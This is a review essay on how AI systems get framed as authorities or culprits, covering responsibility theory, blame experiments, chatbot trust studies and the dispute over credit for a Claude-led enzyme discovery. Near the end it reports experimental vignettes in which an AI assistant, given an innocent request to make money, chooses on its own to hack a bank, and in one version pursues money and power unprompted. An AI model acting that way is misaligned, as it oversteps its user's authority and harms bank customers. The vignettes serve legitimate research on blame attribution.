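# AI as oracle and as culprit in the eyes of media, courts and the public

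## Agency, responsibility and the two framings

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score loan applications, steer cars, mark suspected tumours on scans and answer medical questions. Makers and users often describe such a system as an authority that knows or decides while it works, but journalists, lawyers and the public often describe it as the wrongdoer after it fails and hurts somebody. How people describe a machine's part in a harm may affect whom they blame and who pays. Psychologists, philosophers, legal scholars and media researchers have each studied a part of this pattern.

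Oracle framing describes a system as an authority whose outputs people can rely on. A bank clerk uses it when turning down a loan by saying "the system says you don't qualify". Culprit framing describes a system as the wrongdoer behind a harm. The bank uses this framing if it later writes to the customer that "the system wrongly rejected your application". Headlines about "rogue AI" are a more dramatic version.

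Neither sentence mentions the people at the bank who bought the scoring program and chose the score below which the bank refuses a loan. The bank is the program's deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it also developed the system. Both sentences are examples of agency attribution, which means treating something as the source of an action, with goals, choices or knowledge of its own. The refusal can also be described as the bank's action: the bank lends to nobody who scores below 600, and it calculated this customer's score from a record that still listed a debt she had paid off.

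Part of the effect is grammatical. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" presents ChatGPT as an agent, and a reader may then picture a speaker who means something. Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar may strengthen this habit, but they don't claim that it causes it. Wording that gives human abilities or traits to a system, such as "thinks" or "admitted", is called anthropomorphic language.

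Presenting AI as human-like can encourage people to see it as an oracle or as a culprit. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank, links human-like wording and design to over-trust in a system's outputs and to confusion about which companies and agencies are responsible for it. If a statute says "AI makes a decision", readers can miss the difference between a program's output and an official's choice to act on it. The claim about trust relies on research into voices, names and personas, while the claim about responsibility is mostly an argument about how laws read and needs testing.

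### Three kinds of responsibility

"The AI did it" can mean at least three different things, which an invented case helps distinguish. A housing association uses a program to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. A tenant reports headaches and a yellow boiler flame, both warning signs of carbon monoxide. The program ranks the request as routine, no engineer comes for nine days, and the tenant ends up in hospital. When the firm that sold the program tested it, the product manager saw that it missed gas faults and removed the page showing this from the report for customers. In this example, the law makes landlords pay for injuries from faulty boilers even if they were not careless.

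Causal responsibility falls on the program, because an engineer would have come in time with a different ranking. Moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame, falls on the product manager, who knew of the danger and chose not to warn anyone. Legal responsibility, which concerns who must pay or face punishment, falls on the housing association, although the seller deceived it. Responsibility seldom divides so neatly in real cases. Even here, the repair team that left a request alone for nine days also helped to cause the injury, and the association would probably sue the seller to recover its money.

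These distinctions come from legal philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2004) sets out H. L. A. Hart's version. Hart also wrote of capacity, the ability to understand a norm, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly, which a ranking program lacks. For fault, the entry uses Joel Feinberg's three conditions: the act caused the harm; the agent, by intent or negligence, made harm unduly likely; and the harm that followed was of the kind the act made likely. The product manager meets all three, but the program meets only the first. A court also cannot order the program to pay, because AI systems are not legal persons, meaning humans or organisations that others can sue and that a court can find at fault.

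A newspaper could truthfully print "AI ranking put tenant in hospital", and a reader could easily mistake that causal statement for a moral one.

### Blaming the computer before modern AI

An IBM slide warned in 1979 that nobody can hold a computer accountable. The Blog of the APA (2023), a philosophy blog, applied this warning to machine learning, arguing that an applicant rejected by a program cannot usefully argue with it and may not know whom to petition instead.

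In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) examined whether people who blame a computer mean it. They interviewed 29 male computing students at a Californian university for an hour and a half each, using two scenarios. In one, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, an error led a program to reject a qualified job applicant. 79% of the students thought that computers make decisions, 45% thought that they have intentions, and 83% believed at least one of these. Twenty-one percent consistently blamed the computer for the error.

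That fifth is about six students, so the percentage means little, but the reasons students gave are more informative. Nearly all the reasons for blaming the computer (96%) referred to its place in the chain of events that led to the harm. When the students blamed people, 80% of their reasons referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. They seem to have meant causal responsibility when they blamed the computer and moral responsibility when they blamed people. Friedman and Millett also varied who was in charge (nobody, a hospital orderly or the attending physician) and found no significant change in how readily students blamed the computer, though so few blamed it that the study could hardly have detected one.

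A year later, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* described how such talk affects accountability. It named four barriers to holding people responsible for harm. Many people build a system, so no single person looks responsible. Developers pass off errors as "bugs" that nobody could avoid. Companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. Finally, people make the computer a scapegoat. Nissenbaum reasoned that computers had taken over tasks from humans in positions of responsibility, so the blame that used to go to the human now went to the computer. Once people have one explanation for an injury, they look less hard for others. She compared blaming a computer with blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but has no intentions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum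 co-wrote, applied her argument to machine learning.

Nissenbaum's essay is philosophical and does not count how often people use the computer as a scapegoat, but it adds a motive that the student interviews lack. A company can blame the computer because doing so is convenient, whereas a confused bystander may blame it in good faith.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

Unlike a bullet, a machine that answers questions or changes lanes invites mind perception, in which people judge how far something can plan and act (agency) and how far it can feel (experience). *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) identified these two dimensions from 2,399 online surveys. Respondents compared thirteen characters, including an infant, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot, on capacities such as feeling pain or making plans. Agency and experience together accounted for nearly all the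 variation in the ratings. Judgements about which character more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (0.22). On this account, people can think a machine deserves punishment without believing that it feels anything.

Newer systems fit the scheme imperfectly. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 26 entities, including fourteen AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. The AI systems' average ratings for agency ranged from 22 to 39. Their average ratings for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, ranged from 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software. The Tesla's rating was about level with a chimpanzee's and well below a corporation's. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation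 game Diplomacy, received the highest agency rating of the AI systems but a fairly low rating for moral agency.

Perceived agency alone does not determine how much responsibility people assign to a machine. Across the AI systems, the two were correlated, but more weakly than across the animals, people and objects in the study. Danger may partly explain this, since a car can kill someone, unlike a board-game program. The responsibility measure also has a weakness, because one of its two questions asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and a respondent could give a high rating while thinking mainly of the person.

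Ordinary people also have folk theories, which are informal accounts of how a system works and why it acts as it does. These accounts are often incomplete but still help people predict what a system will do, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026). *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) applies the idea to partly automated cars, whose drivers must keep revising their theories as software updates change the car's behaviour. A wrong theory is more dangerous here than with music recommendations, because a driver who misunderstands the braking can cause a death.

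Specialists hold folk theories as well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), on the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, describes how a true statement about one feature of a system, such as that it is trained to predict the next piece of text, becomes a general account of everything the system is or could become. The same misconceptions appear in scientific publishing, the media, users' reasoning and institutional guidance, so journalists and officials share the public's misconceptions rather than simply correcting them.

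### Gaps and crumple zones

Some philosophers think that a machine's unpredictability can create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human seems to have had enough control or foresight to deserve blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. A manufacturer hands control to the operator through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. For example, someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

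Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement because they keep changing after they leave the factory. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, and the people in the building did not choose it. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

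Matthias's argument is weaker than it looks, partly because of his own examples. He concedes in a footnote that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In another example, the programmer of a system that looks for lung cancer deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer tumours, which was a human decision about who would bear the errors. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time. Its engineers can treat the remaining 6% as a natural property of the system, even though people decided that this rate was good enough to use on patients. Whether a responsibility gap exists therefore depends on whether people are asked to answer for the particular mistake, which perhaps nobody foresaw, or for the choice to expose others to mistakes of that kind.

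When nobody accepts responsibility for a system's failure, people may still blame a human operator who had little control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this operator a moral crumple zone. The operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The standard example is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

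Elish built the concept on older accidents. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand amid contradictory alarms, and they stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. French investigators described several combined causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news outlets led with the pilots' role. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but a CNN report mentioned this only in its second half. Elish compares this coverage with a 1986 article on an earlier Airbus, in which an aviation expert promised a plane "smart enough" to protect its passengers from the pilot's "dumb moves".

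Sometimes the machine is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and a *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story broke. Her cases show that people do not automatically blame a machine when it fails, but she chose them to explain a concept, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame.

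### Three readings of the pattern

The simplest reading of the two framings is that people treat a system as an oracle until it fails and as a culprit afterwards. Elish describes a similar shift in aviation, where regulators and engineers regard automation as safer than humans until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to have been safer. Good evidence for such a shift would show the same people, or at least the same newspapers, describing the same system differently before and after a failure.

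Alternatively, nobody may have changed their mind. A vendor praises a product while a critic is already calling it dangerous, and after an accident reporters turn from the vendor to the critic. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) offer some support for this reading in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found rival pictures of AI circulating at the same time, from passive tool to humanlike "digital mind", and found that professionals used such pictures to cope with difficulties including the question of who is responsible for AI's effects. But they studied talk about AI in general and did not compare coverage before and after particular failures.

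The remaining reading is that people consistently overestimate the machine, so they praise it when things go well and blame it when they go badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists unreasonably high expectations among the reasons people blame computers that disappoint them. If this reading is right, people should rate a system's ability about the same before and after it fails, and those who trusted it most should blame it most. Overestimation could also explain the crumple zone, because people who believe the automation cannot fail can only suspect the human.

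Researchers cannot decide between the three by counting oracle and culprit phrases in the news before and after an accident, because all three predict more culprit phrases afterwards. They also need to know who used each phrase and how much that speaker thought the machine could do.

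## Why people trust a system before it fails

A system usually gains authority in steps. The seller of a bank's loan-scoring program, for example, gives it an impressive name, much as Tesla called its driver assistance Autopilot, and promises better decisions than a clerk could make. For the first few weeks, the clerk reads each applicant's file and compares his own verdict with the score. The two nearly always agree, so reading the files begins to feel like a waste of time. A year later he looks only at the score. When the program marks down a customer for a debt she has paid off, he doesn't see the letter in her file that proves she paid it.

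When people rely on a program, they stop making the checks that could have exposed an error, so the program's record continues to look good. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, in experiments on advice and in interviews with users.

### The effect of the word "algorithm"

People can give advice more weight just because it is attributed to an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them revise their guess. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged people's guesses.

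Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0% means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it completely. The average was 45% when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. At those averages, a person who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 for the algorithm but only to 149 for other people.

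Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They found it again when people forecast songs' positions in the music charts (37% versus 21%) and when people predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (38% versus 26%). They also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating task, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

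The preference may come from what people think an algorithm is. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people for a definition, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. People who think of an algorithm as arithmetic may forget that a calculation can start from guesses.

Even so, participants hardly treated the algorithm as an oracle, since they moved less than halfway towards nearly perfect advice. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's estimate combined the guesses of 314 people. To be accurate, these participants should have replaced their own guess with the estimate. They rated the algorithm above another person as an adviser, but they gave its estimate a weight of only 34% and their own guess the rest.

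### Losing confidence after seeing errors

Confidence in a model can fall quickly once people watch it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet money on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In one study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. Before the betting, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw the model's results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus over ten paid rounds.

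People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although it beat the human forecasters in all five studies. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger in the business school task and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Across the studies, the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's results were also less willing to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing the human forecaster make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce their confidence in the human.

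Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. People who had watched it make ten forecasts expected about 15, still more than twice the true number. But disappointment at an imperfect model cannot be the whole explanation. Among participants who still thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

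These results are evidence against the idea that people overestimate machines equally before and after a failure. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so seeing the model's performance must have caused the drop in confidence. People lower their opinion of a system after seeing it fail, but not far enough. However, nobody gets hurt in a forecasting game, and the researchers asked participants about confidence, not blame.

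Appreciation and aversion are compatible because they mostly occur at different times, before and after people see an algorithm err. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or had no clear preference before they saw any results. Logg and colleagues point out that later authors have cited Dietvorst's work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, when it shows how people react after seeing one err.

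People's trust in an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues gave the airline task to 403 people without showing them any results. When choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% bet on the algorithm, but only 66% did when choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Seventy US national security professionals gave less weight to advice of any kind than 301 members of the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

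Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that people also resist algorithms in medical decisions and in tasks that seem subjective. Romantic attraction seems subjective, yet Logg's participants followed the algorithm when judging it. They were predicting someone else's rating, not choosing a partner for themselves, which may explain the difference.

### Automation bias and errors that nobody sees

Some people follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Logg and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga showed people arguments about logic problems. Participants agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system", a program meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning, than when they thought the same argument came from a human. A year later, Dijkstra reported that participants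 kept this preference even after they saw the system make errors.

That seems to contradict Dietvorst's results, but the feedback in his studies may help to explain the difference. Participants saw the correct answer after every practice forecast and could measure how far the model had missed, which may have made its errors harder to dismiss.

Users outside the laboratory often get no such feedback. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to accept algorithms more readily when they can't see the errors, or can't see the algorithm itself, as is often the case for patients in a doctor's office. A mediocre system can therefore keep a good reputation for years. Some legal systems have also presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone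 gave reason to think otherwise.

### Chatbots and the belief in neutrality

Checking a chatbot should be easier than checking a loan score, because many chatbots link to their sources. For *AI Chatbots for News* (2026), the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India who used chatbots at least once a week. Interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing.

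Most of them took links as proof that an answer was accurate, and few opened the links every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Yet an answer can misreport the page it links to. Voitl and Roth (2026), in *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News*, cite an October 2025 investigation in which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found that popular AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time.

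Interviewees checked an answer mainly when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences. People who check this way miss errors that sound plausible. Those who noticed out-of-date answers, such as last year's American football schedule, did so because they already knew the subject. CNTI describes some of the interviewees' behaviour as automation bias, but the term fits only loosely, because somebody who never opens a link doesn't see the evidence that might contradict the answer.

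Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting wrong information from chatbots but kept using them. CNTI recruited only weekly users, so anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad answer could not take part. This may partly explain why the result looks like the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. Conversation may also make people more forgiving. Interviewees gently corrected the chatbot and asked again, whereas Dietvorst's participants could not correct the model and thought it worse than a human at learning from mistakes.

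Some interviewees also believed that chatbots were neutral. One person in India described them as "nothing but a library", and an American said that they "don't have an opinion". Others assumed that an answer drawn from several viewpoints must be balanced. It may not be if the sources share a bias or the software gives some more weight, and only one of the 53 interviewees asked about weighting. Many Indian interviewees hoped to escape the bias of the mainstream media, although developers train chatbots largely on material from those media.

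Voitl and Roth report that many of CNTI's respondents saw chatbots as neutral, but CNTI describes a split between people who worried about bias in chatbots and people who thought them less biased than other sources. CNTI also cautions, in its study summary *Action, Ease & Personalization*, that the interviews cannot show how common any behaviour is.

### Relying on a system without trusting it

The wider public trusts chatbots much less than these interviewees did. The *Digital News Report 2026*, from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, found that only 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust was much higher among chatbot users (44%) than among non-users (17%). Only 10% of people get news from chatbots in a given week, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, so the low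 average mainly reflects the views of people who don't use them. Such surveys cannot show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them.

Even among users, fewer than half expressed trust. Pew Research Center found that only 24% of Americans who got news from chatbots in 2025 thought it was easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news there that they believed was inaccurate. These doubts do not seem to lead to much checking, since The Decoder reports that only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. Some people, around a third according to Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), even ask a chatbot to help them evaluate a news source.

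CNTI's interviews suggest how people can doubt chatbots and still rely on them in sensible ways. One American called chatbots "an 80/20 source", meaning they gave 80% of the information for 20% of the effort, and warned against taking that 80% "to the bank". Another fully relied on them only for things that did not matter much. Some Indian interviewees used chatbots to understand visa application requirements, then confirmed the steps on official websites.

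Other interviewees took larger risks. Two people in India asked for forecasts of Bitcoin's price or of market swings and traded on the answers immediately. A third, who had lost money by following a chatbot's financial advice, still asked for stock market predictions but was now quite sceptical of them.

People seem to trust a system on a particular question rather than trust AI as a whole. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is untrustworthy and still accept a chatbot's answer that evening because it is quick, clear and probably right. National opinion polls are therefore a poor guide to how carefully a person will check a given answer. The idea of AI as an oracle describes many moments of use fairly well, but not what most people believe about AI.

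### Who gets the credit for a discovery

Saying that an AI system did something can hide people's contributions to a success, just as it can to a failure. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced a finding from its new biology laboratory under a headline that credited the model, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria, which scientists developed into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic wrote that Claude had discovered the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system's function was still unknown.

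People had nevertheless done much of the work. Anthropic's staff set up the research group, trained Claude in biology and built a laboratory. The same announcement says that agents, copies of the model that carry out tasks with some independence, collaborate with humans "in every step of the process". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes that about 950 agents took part in the search, but human scientists perform all of the laboratory work. News coverage could make the model sound more independent and more human. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) credited an AI agent that had "spotted DNA repeats by eye".

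Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist from the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. He told *The New York Times* that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work (republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). According to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, he had studied the enzyme system for four years and suspected that the discovery had drawn on his work. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

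Mestre was more cautious in an early October CNN story, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). He called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Who deserves the credit depends on which explanation is right. If Claude somehow reproduced what the Copenhagen team had typed into it, much of the credit should go to that team. If Anthropic's scientists steered the agents towards the enzymes, they deserve more credit than the headline gave them. The two groups may also have found the same system independently, as happens fairly often in science. In that case the search was original, even if Mestre's team found the system first. The instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents and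 Claude's training data would help settle the question.

Saying that the machine acted can suit its owner whether the result is good or bad. Anthropic also advertises a product it sells when it credits Claude, while a company that blames its chatbot for a mistake distances itself from its product.

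## How people divide blame between machines and humans

People divide blame for a failure between a machine and the people around it, as they do with credit for a discovery. Psychologists mostly study this by giving people vignettes, short invented stories about a crash or a crime, and asking them to rate how much blame each party deserves. The results look contradictory at first. In one set of experiments, people blamed drivers more than their automated cars, but in another they blamed automated cars more than human drivers.

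### Blame as a series of questions

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) treats blame as a judgement about a person or group that the blamer must be able to justify. Anger needs no justification, and people can feel it about bad weather. People can also think an act is wrong without blaming the person who did it.

Their Path Model of Blame describes how people reach this judgement. They settle a series of questions roughly in order, and an early answer can make later questions unnecessary:

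1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did that person or group bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, did they have a good reason? A good reason leaves little blame, and an unjustified act earns the most.
5. If not, should they have prevented it (obligation), and could they have prevented it (capacity)?

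Suppose a partly automated car is driving itself along a motorway while its owner supervises. A man is crouching in the slow lane to change a tyre. The car fails to recognise him and keeps going. The owner notices him one second before impact and brakes too late, and the man dies.

The death violates a norm, and the car, its owner and its manufacturer all helped to cause it. Of these, only the owner and the manufacturer are people or groups of people. Under the model, the car is a cause in the same way as ice on the road, and anyone who blames it has already treated it as an agent. Nobody wanted the man to die, so the next step is to ask who was obliged to prevent his death. The owner had to watch the road, and the manufacturer had to test its software.

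Capacity is harder to judge. The owner probably could not have reacted in one second. The manufacturer could have prevented the death if its own tests had shown that the car failed to detect crouching people. If a manager saw those results and released the software anyway to meet a deadline, people would treat the release as intentional and ask whether the deadline justified it.

The owner should therefore receive little blame, but people may assign more. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people blame these drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Supervising a car is monotonous, so drivers' minds wander, and they need time to work out what is happening when the automation fails. People may not consider whether the driver could have prevented the crash, or they may overestimate how quickly a bored supervisor can react.

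Researchers also disagree about the order in which people answer these questions. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies to Malle and colleagues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. Someone who hears that the car's owner was looking at her phone might blame her first and then decide that she, more than the car, caused the death.

*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how communities normally limit blame by expecting people to support accusations with evidence, because false ones can do damage. A machine cannot dispute an accusation, so people may need less evidence to blame one.

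### Drivers and their automated cars

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five studies that used stories about fatal crashes. Most of the cars had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and could take over. Either could be a human or a machine. In one type of story, the primary driver was on a safe course, but the secondary driver swerved and killed a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In the other type, the primary driver headed for a pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, so both made a mistake.

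The first study had 786 American participants, who rated each driver on scales from 0 to 100. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, lists the average ratings, which combine blame with causal responsibility. A secondary driver who swerved wrongly received about the same rating whether it was a machine (84) or a human (87). When both drivers made a mistake, participants gave the machine a lower rating than the human. The machine received 57 and the human 73 when the machine drove and the human supervised. When the roles were reversed, the machine received 53 and the human 78.

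Two machines that made the same pair of mistakes received about 68 each. The presence of a human lowered the machine's rating by 11 to 15 points, even though the machine behaved the same way. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but the human did not absorb all the blame, since the machine still received more than half of the available points.

The participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, both before they read about the crash and, in the second study, afterwards, so a belief that the automation could not fail does not seem to explain why people suspected the human. Awad and Levine leave the cause open but suggest that people may be unsure what kind of thing a machine driver is.

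The gap in blame between human and machine, adjusted for which driver acted last, varied widely. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 points when 375 people read realistic newspaper-style reports, and only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans did the same. A gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is weak support for Awad and Levine's warning that juries may let carmakers off too lightly, even though it went in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups.

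A score of 25 or 30 on the scale can mean that people hardly blame someone at all. In the studies, a passenger in a fully automated car, who had no part in the driving, still received up to 33 points. The makers of an ordinary car received 36 when its human driver failed to avoid a pedestrian.

### The same mistake by a human or a machine

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which no driver shared control. The participants, 198 in the first study and another 317 in the second, each read several stories about driving mistakes, either all about human drivers or all about automated ones. The situations were simple or complex, and the second study also included novel ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

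People blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistake, although the gap was small and the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. They also assigned less blame in harder situations, as the capacity step of the Path Model predicts. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, as expected if people overestimate machines, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame. Participants also thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake, though they answered after reading a series of crash stories, which may have influenced them. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they did not test this.

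Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, compared reactions to humans and machines far beyond driving. They randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing, in dozens of scenarios. They conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the statistical model behind this slogan, which in simplified form is:

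judgement of a machine = a + b × harm

judgement of a human = c + d × (harm × intention)

The researchers estimate the values of a to d from the ratings. The second formula multiplies harm by intention, so people judge a human mildly for causing terrible harm purely by accident. The first formula leaves out intention, so a lack of it does not soften their judgement of a machine.

In stories about clear driving accidents, people were willing to excuse the human completely but not the machine. They judged humans more harshly than machines for plagiarism, for misusing a national flag and for unfair hiring. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people tend to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's act, but a moderate amount in a machine's. People therefore judge a human more leniently than a machine when the act looks accidental, and more harshly when it looks deliberate.

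*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) connects this finding to an earlier experiment with the trolley problem, in which someone can kill one person to save several. People in that experiment expected robots, more than humans, to make the sacrifice. However, when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated it with 200 people, the difference was slight and not statistically significant.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of unfair hiring. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a personnel specialist or an algorithm that discriminated against women when rating CVs from one to five stars. Amazon once developed and then scrapped a program that did this. Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they were less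 likely to think that prejudice motivated it. They were more outraged if the algorithm's programmers worked for a company with a reputation for sexism. People also praised companies less when an algorithm, rather than staff, reduced inequality.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than a human who did the same thing. This was a conference poster, and its short summary does not explain the reversal. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups can't explain the disagreement. People's ideas about prejudiced software may be too unsettled for studies to get the same result every time.

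### An AI assistant hacks a bank

The driving studies do not cover chatbots that can act on a user's behalf and may commit a crime to fulfil an innocent request. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this situation in five studies with British and American participants, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In every study, someone hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank and steals millions of dollars.

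In Study 1, fifty people read that a user named Henry Brown asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and that the system decided to hack the bank. On scales from 0 to 100, mean blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. Participants also thought the AI had done more than Brown to cause the loss (80.4 versus 42.2) and was better able to foresee it (67.9 versus 38.1). Of the explanations they gave for their answers, 26% mentioned intention or foresight and 20% mentioned autonomy.

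Study 2 varied how much the AI decided for itself. For some of its roughly 160 participants, Brown explicitly ordered the AI to hack the bank. Others read a version close to the original story. In a third version Brown only told the AI that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI began to seek money and power of its own accord. Study 3, with 160 new participants, swapped the roles in the first two versions, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. These were the average blame ratings:

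| Instruction | Who hacked the bank | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Brown told the AI to make money | AI | 50 | 74 |
| None: the AI chose its own goal | AI | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank | Brown | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told Brown to make money | Brown | 94 | 26 |

When the instruction was innocent, people put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime. Letting the AI choose its goal as well as its method made no measurable difference. When the instruction was criminal, people blamed humans more than AIs, both for giving the order and for obeying it. An AI that obeyed an order to hack received 47 points of blame, while a human who obeyed the same order received 87.

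Carro and Lagnado explain this by a difference in autonomy. A human can refuse an order, while people may see an obedient AI as a tool under its user's control. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which both parties were human and people generally saw the one who carried out the act as its main cause.

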